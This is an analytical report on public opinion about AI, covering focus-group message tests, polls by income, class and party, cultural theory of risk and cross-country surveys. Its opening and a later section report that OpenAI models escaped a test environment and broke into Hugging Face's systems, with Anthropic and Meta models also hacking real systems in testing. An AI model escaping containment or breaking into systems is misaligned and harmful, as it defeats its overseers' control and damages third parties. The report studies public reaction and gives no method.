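In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and the company called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Nolan wrote that the incident sounded more like science fiction than a technical report, and that experts considered it a wake-up call (*OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

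Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. The firm held one round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August. It opened its script with everyday harms, hoping to earn credibility before it raised catastrophic risks.

In July, the script's section on catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives, who made up half of the audience, did not. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, both liberals and conservatives in August found catastrophic risks plausible, whereas the earlier groups had seen the warnings as conjecture and fearmongering.

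Slovic's work suggests why a break-in that killed nobody could have this effect. He argued that a train crash may kill many people but change few minds, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can alarm a whole country if people take it as a signal of worse to come, as many Americans did after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

This is still weak evidence that the incident made the difference, because the groups were small, Engagious didn't assign people at random to hear about it, and the firm changed other parts of the script too. Removing the three executives might have helped with conservatives by itself, if those participants disliked or distrusted the men. Admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction could also make sceptics less resistant without any incident. A proper test would randomly assign liberals and conservatives,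 as separate groups, to scripts with the executives, the incident, both or neither.

Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films like these lead people to treat an AI takeover as entertainment. But these participants were taking the danger seriously when they made the comparison, although the script had prompted it by mentioning Hollywood. Once something real has happened, a familiar film may help people understand it.

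Some liberals in the groups also liked the proposed rules but expected companies to break them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. People who are convinced of the danger may still not support a campaign if they doubt that its proposals would work.

### The September warnings

On 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a fuller account of the incident. By then, Anthropic and Meta had said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as one of a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

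Coxon resigned the next day, 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and left in alarm at what he had seen (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them express more fear in private than in the press (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

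Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) notes that most of the earlier criticism targeted OpenAI, while Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. This time, two people still working at Anthropic confirmed some of what their former colleague had said. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views on X and set off a panic among people who hadn't known that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

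The post's high view count on X is some evidence against the idea that people avoid messages about death, but it is weak because a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Trippenbach and colleagues also expect bold warnings to attract attention at first and lose it later, so even a very large audience in the first week would be consistent with their explanation.

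Who delivered the warnings may have mattered. Conservatives in the July focus groups had little reason to trust executives who warn about AI while selling it. Coxon seems to have anticipated this suspicion when he insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt. Somebody who quits a job to deliver a warning is harder to accuse of advertising. No experiment appears to have compared warnings from a resigning researcher with warnings from a chief executive, though one would be easy to run because both have said much the same thing.

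Amodei has argued that neither his warnings nor those of other AI leaders are the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. In remarks from August quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed a decades-old crisis of trust, in which people suspect companies and governments of looking for new ways to take advantage of them. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it fits the research on anger, since people who already feel cheated by technology companies need little prompting to blame them for something new.

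### Did the news change public opinion?

Pollsters can detect an effect of the news only if they ask the same question before and after it.

| Date in 2026 | News | Surveys and focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| 19–23 March | | Quinnipiac poll |
| 22–28 June | | Pew survey |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | |
| 28–29 July | | First Engagious groups |
| August | | Reuters/Ipsos poll |
| 13 and 20 August | | Second Engagious groups |
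| 26 August | Fuller account of the incident | |
| 7–8 September | Pachocki's warning; Coxon's resignation | |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos poll |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes its new poll |

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which ran one poll before both the incident and the warnings and another after them. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, so there is no sign of an effect. But the question is a poor test of fears about catastrophe, because a person can be horrified that an AI model broke into another company's computers and still expect AI to do no harm in their own daily life. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better measure, but the pollster has published no earlier result for it.

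Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 American adults said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so chance could explain the rise. The "new high" was the highest reading in a series that began only in March. Because the August poll came after OpenAI's disclosure, the comparison can't show whether the July incident changed opinion. At most it could show an effect of events between the two polls, including Coxon's resignation.

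Pew Research Center's latest measure of concern dates from just before the incident, so it can't show whether the incident changed opinion. In Britain, YouGov found 75% concerned about a threat to humanity before any of the events of 2026, so the American figure of 73% need not be a result of those events. Expectations of harm in Quinnipiac's polls had already risen sharply by March, and whatever caused that rise may have continued into the summer.

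No national effect on conservatives like the one in the focus groups is visible so far. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% after 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The polls are too far apart in time to show how much of the liberal rise came after July, or whether conservative concern fell and then recovered.

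The focus groups and the polls may both be right. Three or four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, most of the August focus group participants knew nothing about it until they heard a clear, full account. If hearing such an account made an extra 10 people in 100 think of AI as harmful, and three in ten Americans heard one, the national figure would rise by 3 points, which a poll of this size can't reliably distinguish from chance. The September warnings probably reached more people, since 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

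Incidents might also affect salience more than concern. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American online magazine, its political data director, Lakshya Jain, recalled the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown beforehand that voters disliked the idea, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI an important issue to voters. If AI follows the same course, most of the change will not show up in polls about whether people are concerned, because the majority already was.

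Researchers could get a better answer from any survey that was collecting responses when the news broke, by comparing people who answered in the days before 21 July, or before 8 September, with people who answered the same questions in the days after. Chance would largely decide who answered before or after the date, although people who reply quickly to surveys may differ from those who need reminders. The comparison would show the immediate effect of the news across the whole public, including people who never heard it. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation, but polling companies that interview people every day probably already have the data.

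## How do class and economic position change what people fear?

Rich Americans think much better of AI than poor Americans do, but they are nearly as likely to be concerned about it. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults shows how the answers vary with household income. The last two rows cover only the 800 respondents who had jobs.

| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
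|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 54% | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Excited about AI | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% |
| Concerned about AI | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| Concerned AI may make my job obsolete | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% |
| Use AI at work | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% |

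If about one adult in ten lives in a household with an income above $200,000 a year, the top band contains about 140 people and its figures have a margin of error of about 10 points. The 19-point gap between the top and bottom bands on harm in daily life is still too large to be chance, but the 5-point gap between the bottom band and the middle two could be. A year earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) also found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit. In its international survey, Ipsos (2026) found that people on higher incomes were the least nervous about AI, although more than a third at every income level worried that it would replace their job within five years.

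Education makes less difference than income. In Quinnipiac's poll, 58% of people without a degree and 51% of those with one expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. So did 59% of blue-collar workers and 50% of white-collar workers.

White-collar workers, however, were more likely than blue-collar workers to fear that AI would make their own job obsolete, by 32% to 22%. With perhaps 500 white-collar and 300 blue-collar respondents, the margin of error on that gap is about 8 points. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 45% of graduate workers worried about AI replacing their job, compared with 34% of other workers. Graduate workers were also more likely to be excited about AI making their work easier or more interesting, by 41% to 28%.

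Worry is more common when the question covers the whole household. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, and the share varied little by age, gender or education.

### Age, gender and use of AI

Gender, age and knowledge of AI explain little of the 19-point gap between the poorest and richest income bands. In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good. But even if women made up 60% of the poorest band and 40% of the richest, this would account for only about 2 points of the gap. Age can't explain much either, because every generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers gave nearly the same answer (52% to 58%). People who say they know hardly anything about AI are somewhat more negative and somewhat poorer, but by a similar calculation this accounts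 for only about 1 point.

AI use is harder to rule out as an explanation because it rises so steeply with income. *How are Americans using AI*, from the think tank Brookings, also reports that use at work increases sharply with education and income. Quinnipiac didn't publish views of harm separately for users and non-users within each income band, so we can't tell from its tables whether income or AI use matters more. The influence could also run in either direction, because people who find AI useful may come to like it, and people who already like it are more likely to try it.

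King's College London surveyed 1,000 British students and found that 77% used AI at least a few times a month for their studies, compared with 46% of workers for their jobs. Students also thought better of AI than the general public did, with 43% calling it positive for humanity against 24%. Yet 55% of students expected it to cause widespread unemployment, almost the same as the public's 57%. Heavier use seems to go with a better opinion of AI, but not with less worry about jobs. Nearly all students of both sexes use AI, but a gender gap remains, with 52% of the men and 39% of the women saying it was good for humanity.

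### Fear for one's own job, or distrust of the system?

A material explanation of these patterns is that people fear whatever threatens their own work and income. If so, worry should be highest in occupations whose tasks AI can do, lower among builders and carers, and lowest among the retired.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries. They found that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than others about AI's negative effects. They connect this to research by the public relations firm Edelman, in which poorer people trusted institutions less and were more likely to feel aggrieved. On this view, people who are doing well see AI as part of a system that works for them, while others see it as one more thing the powerful are doing to them, on top of whatever else has made their lives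 more pressured and less stable. The survey report, *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025), likewise describes people who expect AI to make their lives worse in deeply personal ways. If this explanation is right, distrustful people should expect harm from AI everywhere, including in areas unrelated to their jobs.

The figures on health care fit this prediction. Poor Americans were almost twice as likely as rich ones to expect AI to do more harm than good in health care. Fear of losing a job can't easily explain that gap, but unequal access to good doctors might. People who can barely afford to see a doctor may suspect that they will be given AI as a cheap substitute.

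Other results from the same poll fit this explanation less well. Asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 45% of the poorest band and 48% of the richest said no, and hardly anyone in any band said yes. Among graduates, 54% said no, compared with 43% of people without degrees. If distrust of AI's leaders is this evenly spread across bands, it can't explain why the poor expect more harm. General distrust of institutions still might, because richer people could distrust AI's leaders but trust other institutions, such as the courts.

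Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence is indirect, because it comes from two separate surveys. Poorer people were more worried about AI in one and more distrustful in the other, but both could be linked to income without distrust causing the worry. A better test would be to ask the same people about both, then check whether income still predicted fear among people with equal trust in institutions. Battiston and colleagues asked their respondents how far they trusted government, parties, unions and "tech tycoons", so they may already have the data for this test.

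#### The case of professionals

Professionals are a good test of whether fear depends only on how exposed people's work is to language models. Their work is highly exposed, so if it does, they should be the most fearful people in Britain. King's College London cites research by its lecturer Bouke Klein Teeselink that found exposure in Britain rises with pay and education. Firms and occupations with more exposure have hired fewer people since 2022, mainly in junior positions.

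They worry more than others about their own jobs, as the material explanation predicts. But exposure only means that AI can do or help with part of the work. A solicitor whose software drafts contracts may lose her job, or she may take on twice as many clients. The same person can therefore reasonably be both worried and excited, and the British graduates were more worried and more excited than others. The material explanation can account for this optimism if it includes what people hope to gain. When asked what they would do if AI took over the routine parts of their job, 35% of non-graduates expected none of the benefits on offer, such as learning new skills or working fewer hours, compared with 17% of graduates.

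Seniority also matters. The highest-earning Americans use AI at work the most but worry about their jobs the least, whereas they would worry the most if concern depended only on exposure. This may be because they have savings, or because they decide whom to replace. When King's College London asked the British public which workers were most at risk, 38% chose junior staff in professional roles and only 12% chose senior managers. Professionals are so varied that a campaign can't treat them as one audience, since a partner in a law firm and a trainee have different reasons to care about AI.

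Exposure predicts quite well who worries about their own job. Grievance is a plausible explanation for why poorer people have a lower opinion of AI in general, but it has not been tested.

### An experiment in three countries

Battiston and colleagues' experiment can show whether a political message about automation works best on the people with most to lose. They registered their plans in advance and surveyed 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Respondents knew little about how language models work. Only 24% of the control group picked the correct description, about predicting patterns, from a choice of three, which is fewer than would have picked it by guessing.

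About 2,700 people read each of three short speeches by a fictional politician. The pessimistic speech promised to protect workers, while the optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

| Effect compared with reading nothing, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
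|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses in their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Give pro-market reasons | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear effect |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany the rise was only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

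Participants could also choose from nine policies. Some would promote the technology, others would restrain it, and others would compensate people for its effects. The optimistic and balanced speeches raised support for promoting innovation through tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Support for restraining automation with a tax on robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. But support for compensation, such as a higher minimum wage or a universal income, rose by nearly the same amount after all three speeches, including the cheerful one. Among participants who said they had paid attention, the rise was just under 3 points each time. Thinking about automation at all seems to have been enough. (The paper's discussion section says that the speeches did not increase demand for redistribution, which contradicts these estimates.)

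#### Who responded to the pessimistic speech

The class differences are surprising. The table shows how the pessimistic speech affected willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, which called for protecting workers. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | People | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11,417 | +0.9 | −1.1 to 2.9 |
| University-educated | 3,883 | 0.0 | −3.1 to 3.1 |
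| Blue-collar workers | 1,303 | −5.2 | −10.7 to 0.3 |
| People in occupations exposed to AI | 5,703 | +2.9 | 0.2 to 5.6 |
| Not in work, education or training | 3,867 | +5.2 | 2.1 to 8.3 |
| Over 65 | 2,664 | +7.7 | 4.0 to 11.4 |

The speech had its largest effect on people over 65, most of whom have no job to lose. The group outside work and education, a third of the sample, must also consist largely of pensioners. Blue-collar workers may even have become less willing to sign the petition meant to protect them, and they became 6.1 points more willing to sign the balanced one. With twelve subgroups and twelve estimates for each, some of these results are probably due to chance, but the result for over-65s remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

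Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were worried about society rather than about their own jobs, which counts against a purely material explanation. Pensioners may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. That would fit the American message test, in which over-65s with adult children responded most strongly to warnings about jobs. The small rise among people in exposed occupations gives the material explanation some support.

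People with lower incomes and less education were more likely to drop out of the study at the questions about the speech, which the control group never saw. This weakness matters particularly for class because it made the groups' incomes differ. In the control group, 50% had below-median incomes, compared with 46–47% of those who read a speech. Reweighting the groups to match did not weaken the main results. The paper doesn't split the petition results by income, so occupation and education have to serve as proxies.

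The effects on policy views were also no longer detectable when 2,991 participants answered again a couple of months later. But with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up would have had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point effect even if it had not faded at all, so some of the effect may have survived.

### Unrest and who will gain

British people disagree about how much disruption AI will bring, but few expect to share in the profits. A King's College London survey offered people three views of AI and jobs. The first column shows the share who chose the view that AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest. The second shows the share who thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

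| Group | Expect civil unrest | Benefits go to investors and large companies |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 22% | 65% |
| Workers | 23% | 64% |
| University students | 34% | 57% |
| Employers | 10% | 58% |

Students appear far more likely than the general public to expect unrest, partly because 31% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 10% of students. Among people who gave an opinion, 38% of students and 32% of the public expected unrest. People who expect unrest may not plan to take part in it.

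Employers differ from workers more than graduates differ from non-graduates on many of these questions. Among workers, 54% expected AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates, compared with 37% of employers. Half of the employers said they would see redundancies caused by AI as a straightforward business decision or a positive step. This suggests that making decisions about AI may matter more than having gone to university. Still, 63% of employers were worried about the economic effect of job losses, and only 18% thought everyone would share fairly in the benefits.

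Public support for sharing the gains is moderate. According to King's College London, 53% wanted the government to guarantee retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 53% wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax to fund it. Among employers, 43% opposed the tax.

### How unions and politicians use class

Warnings about job loss come from both left and right. In October 2025, the left-wing American senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years. He called for a robot tax and a 32-hour work week. A month later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed making large companies report how many people they laid off because of AI. The Teamsters, the American truck drivers' union, have campaigned to keep a trained human in the cab of self-driving trucks.

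Such warnings can change opinions, as the three-country experiment showed, but they may win fewer votes than warnings about other threats to jobs. Battiston and colleagues cite a study by Borwein and colleagues, in which promises to protect workers helped a candidate less when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Unlike automation, offshoring gives voters a foreign rival to resent. Making the threat personal might help. In research by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues also describe, workers watched videos of language models doing the main tasks of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

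Fears about AI and work can also be explained in terms of dignity. In Seismic's focus groups, people often spoke about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Americans were worried about work even though unemployment was only 4.2%, and infer that they cared about the quality of jobs as well as the number. That inference is shaky, because people can fear future unemployment even when few are out of work. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, highlights another sign of wounded dignity in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). It cites Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to work for an AI supervisor. In households with incomes under $50,000, 20% were willing, compared with 11–13% of everyone else, possibly because some poorer people see little benefit in having a human boss.

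Unions also warn about surveillance and about managers who let software make their decisions. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft law that would give workers the right to have a human review important decisions AI makes about them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European Union survey in which 84% said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and make decisions transparent. But almost anyone would agree with that, including people who would never join a campaign over it. No published experiment seems to have tested a message about workplace surveillance on its own.

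Most British people think investors and large companies will take the benefits of AI, but this complaint may not make a strong message. Messages about inequality did poorly in Trippenbach and colleagues' American test. The belief may be so common that it no longer makes people angry. It may also be too general, since "the rich will get richer" doesn't include a specific demand.

Attacks on a technology elite go further by naming the people responsible. Sanders calls them oligarchs, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, warns of "techno-feudalism". This message has an audience in Britain too. Diffusion's *UK Compass* quotes a woman in Lancashire as saying, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." She is a former teacher, so the feeling isn't confined to manual workers.

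The three-country experiment included a weak test of this message. The pessimistic speech said that "tech tycoons" would take most of the benefits, and the optimistic speech didn't mention tycoons. Among participants who had paid attention, the pessimistic speech raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies by 2.5 points and the optimistic one by 2.4. The balanced speech, which also mentioned tycoons, raised it by 4.8. These results give no sign that naming tycoons has a reliable effect, though one sentence in a speech about jobs can't show what a whole campaign against billionaires would do.

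### Why worry about a job stays private

In Britain, 36% of graduate workers and 24% of other workers think they will probably have to retrain for another career because of AI. Many people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups saw retraining as their own responsibility, so a warning about jobs can persuade someone to retrain without leading them to demand anything from politicians.

People can hold this view and still want help. The British majority in favour of guaranteed retraining suggests that many would welcome a government scheme. A campaign might therefore do better to ask for a right to paid retraining than to warn again that jobs are at risk, because people who already plan to retrain on their own could demand that right together. Nobody appears to have tested which appeal works better.

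People also struggle to tell when AI is the reason someone is out of work. Advertised entry-level vacancies in Britain have fallen by about a third since 2022, but only 10% of the public in a King's College London survey said AI was the main cause. More blamed employment costs or a weak economy, and 31% blamed a combination of factors. A graduate who gets no reply to fifty applications can't tell whether AI is the reason, and never meets the other applicants. When a factory closes, by contrast, the people affected know one another and can see who made the decision.

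Some people do share this private worry with others. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up survey, about half of respondents said they had become politically active on automation and AI or would do so in future, but most of them meant discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. Unions traditionally begin to organise through conversations at work, but only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

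## How do culture, country and party change what people fear?

In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider than the 19-point gap between the poorest and richest Americans on whether AI would harm them in daily life, although the questions differ. Both parties have supporters at every income level, so money and jobs are unlikely to explain the whole party gap.

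One possible explanation is the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, divides it into two claims. The first is that beliefs about danger help keep a way of life going, because a group has a reason to punish rule-breakers if it thinks they endanger the innocent. The second is that people readily notice dangers that help justify their way of life and overlook those that would discredit it. On this view, people who argue about whether nuclear power is safe are partly arguing about what kind of society they want.

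Kahan measures people's values on two scales. One runs from individualism, the belief that people should fend for themselves, to communitarianism, the belief that society should look after its members. The other runs from hierarchy, in which rank, sex or family decides what a person may do, to egalitarianism. Each person's answers to questions such as whether the government interferes too much in everyday life give them one position on each scale. Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each outlook, so the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and researchers could not use the theory to make a clear prediction about that person.

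The predictions are fairly definite for industrial and environmental dangers. Individualists should doubt the warnings, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists should doubt them too, because the warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians already blame industry for inequality and selfishness, so they should readily believe that it is also dangerous.

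### The same facts, different conclusions

In December 2006, Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, a field few people knew about, which involves engineering extremely small materials (Kahan and Rejeski 2009, *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*). Of about 1,850 Americans, 1,500 gave their opinion without reading anything first. The other 350 first read two paragraphs, one on benefits such as cheaper energy and better medicine, the other on risks such as toxic particles and invisible spying devices.

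The table shows average scores on a four-point scale, on which a higher score means more benefit relative to risk.

| Group | Read nothing | Read both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information left the overall average unchanged but moved people with different values in opposite directions. Individualists had been slightly less favourable than communitarians, by 0.08 points, but were 0.19 points more favourable after receiving the information. The gap shifted by 0.27 points on a scale three points long, a modest effect. The evidence is weaker for hierarchy than for individualism, because the hierarchy result met only a lenient 10% threshold in a one-sided test.

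The experiment also found that giving people information about nanotechnology did not make them more favourable to it on average, contrary to the common belief that people will like new technologies once they know more. Yet among people who had already heard a lot about nanotechnology, 83% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan attributes this gap to enthusiasts learning about new technologies first, and says pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect". The same mistake is easy to make about AI, since people who use it also tend to think better of it.

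Two further experiments varied the messenger and the frame. In one, participants read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional experts and tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Opinions converged when experts with values like the participants' own appeared on both sides.

In the experiment on frames, everyone read balanced information about nanotechnology, but the researchers emphasised different uses of it. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians more risk, and emphasising pollution monitoring did the reverse. A frame about companies making money by cleaning up the environment did not please both sides, though the researchers had hoped it would. Emphasising that nanotechnology could protect people from poisoned water or biological weapons made participants think the technology itself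 was more dangerous.

### Do values predict fear of AI?

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), which uses political views in place of Kahan's scales. It applies cultural theory to a large Pew survey of Americans and groups respondents by their pattern of worries about AI. It then predicts who falls into each group from ideology, party and demographics, including age and income. This can show whether worries cluster by politics, but party is only a rough guide to a person's views on hierarchy or individualism.

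A British survey is more informative. The British Social Attitudes report *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. These dimensions are similar but not identical to Kahan's. For each of eight uses of AI, the researchers subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score between −3 and 3.

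| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
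| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People's values affect their concern about AI most when the state uses it to police people or decide what they are owed, and hardly at all when a hospital uses it to look for cancer. This largely fits cultural theory and resembles the nanotechnology result, where the use people had in mind affected their view of the whole technology. A campaign about police facial recognition will probably divide left from right, unlike one about unreliable medical software.

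People on the left and right differed more in their concerns than in the benefits they saw. Mental health chatbots were seen as beneficial by 36% of the left and 35% of the right, but 68% of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right. Most of the differences remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills, although political views explained only a small part of people's attitudes.

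### The party gap in the United States

The gap between American liberals and conservatives seems to be new. In YouGov's polls on whether AI could end humanity, the two groups were almost equally worried in 2023, and only liberals have become more worried since. The nanotechnology experiment produced the same pattern on a small scale. Liberals started out more favourable than conservatives, but became more worried once they had read about the subject and ended up less favourable than conservatives.

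Cultural theory can explain the present gap. Democrats tend to be more egalitarian and more suspicious of big business, so they should find warnings about a powerful industry more believable. But older American research pointed the other way. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward in which conservatives distrusted AI more. Cultural theory could explain that too, because a machine that replaces human judgement threatens an established order. If the theory fits both results equally well, neither is much evidence for it. Kahan sensibly accepts that the dangers a group takes up depend on history, but this makes the theory hard to apply to a technology with so little history.

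A simpler explanation may be that Republicans are less worried because a Republican president is in office and his administration supports the AI industry. People who side with experts who share their values probably side with like-minded politicians too. If this is the main reason, the gap between the parties could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president who supported the industry.

The gap in worry doesn't mean that Republicans oppose regulation. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. If three in ten adults are Republicans, and everyone who didn't want the standards was a Republican, about 53% of Republicans would still have wanted them. The true figure is almost certainly higher, though this calculation can't rule out a sizeable difference between the parties.

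Evidence from elsewhere mostly shows little connection between ideology and support for AI rules. Sippy and colleagues found that support was equally high on the British left and right. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed people in seven countries including the United States, found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI required regulation. That result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a difference among Americans.

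Germany may be an exception. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people with a Bayesian network, a model of which answers help to predict which others. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. They sorted people by voting intention into left, right and other, and "other" included non-voters, so some of the political effect may reflect distance from politics.

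### How countries compare

In Ipsos's international polls, people in English-speaking countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia have repeatedly been among the most nervous about AI, and people in several Asian countries among the most excited. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* allows a more careful comparison, although China and India are its only Asian countries. In December 2025, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people, including at least 2,000 in each country.

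In a conjoint experiment across seven countries, people chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Randomising the features let the researchers measure how much each one affected people's choices. With the seven countries combined, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%.

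| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should regulate | At what level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Among the highest | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | Among the highest | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Somewhat lower | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | Somewhat lower | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
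| South Africa | Lower still | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Lower still | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Among the highest | Not clearly different from zero | Government | National |

The preference for safety is stronger in Britain and the United States than in China and India. When people are asked simply whether AI requires regulation, support is still lower in India, but China is level with Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents may want the state to direct AI without fearing it very much, in which case it would be a mistake to treat their support for regulation as a sign of worry.

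### Why countries might differ

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India want growth from technology more than people in richer countries do. Poverty alone can't explain this, because Brazil and South Africa are not rich either, and people there preferred safety more strongly than people in India did. The experience of growth might explain it. Incomes have risen much faster in China and India in recent decades than in Brazil or South Africa, so Chinese and Indian people have more reason to expect a new technology to improve their lives. Seven countries are far too few to test this.

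Trust in government is a less convincing explanation. It could make people in China more relaxed about AI, but within countries it didn't predict support for regulation. In Britain, Diffusion found that 80% of people distrust the government's ability to control AI, but 85% want stronger laws. Trust may matter more for who people think should regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that where states are less able to govern complex technology, as in Brazil, people are more open to letting companies regulate themselves.

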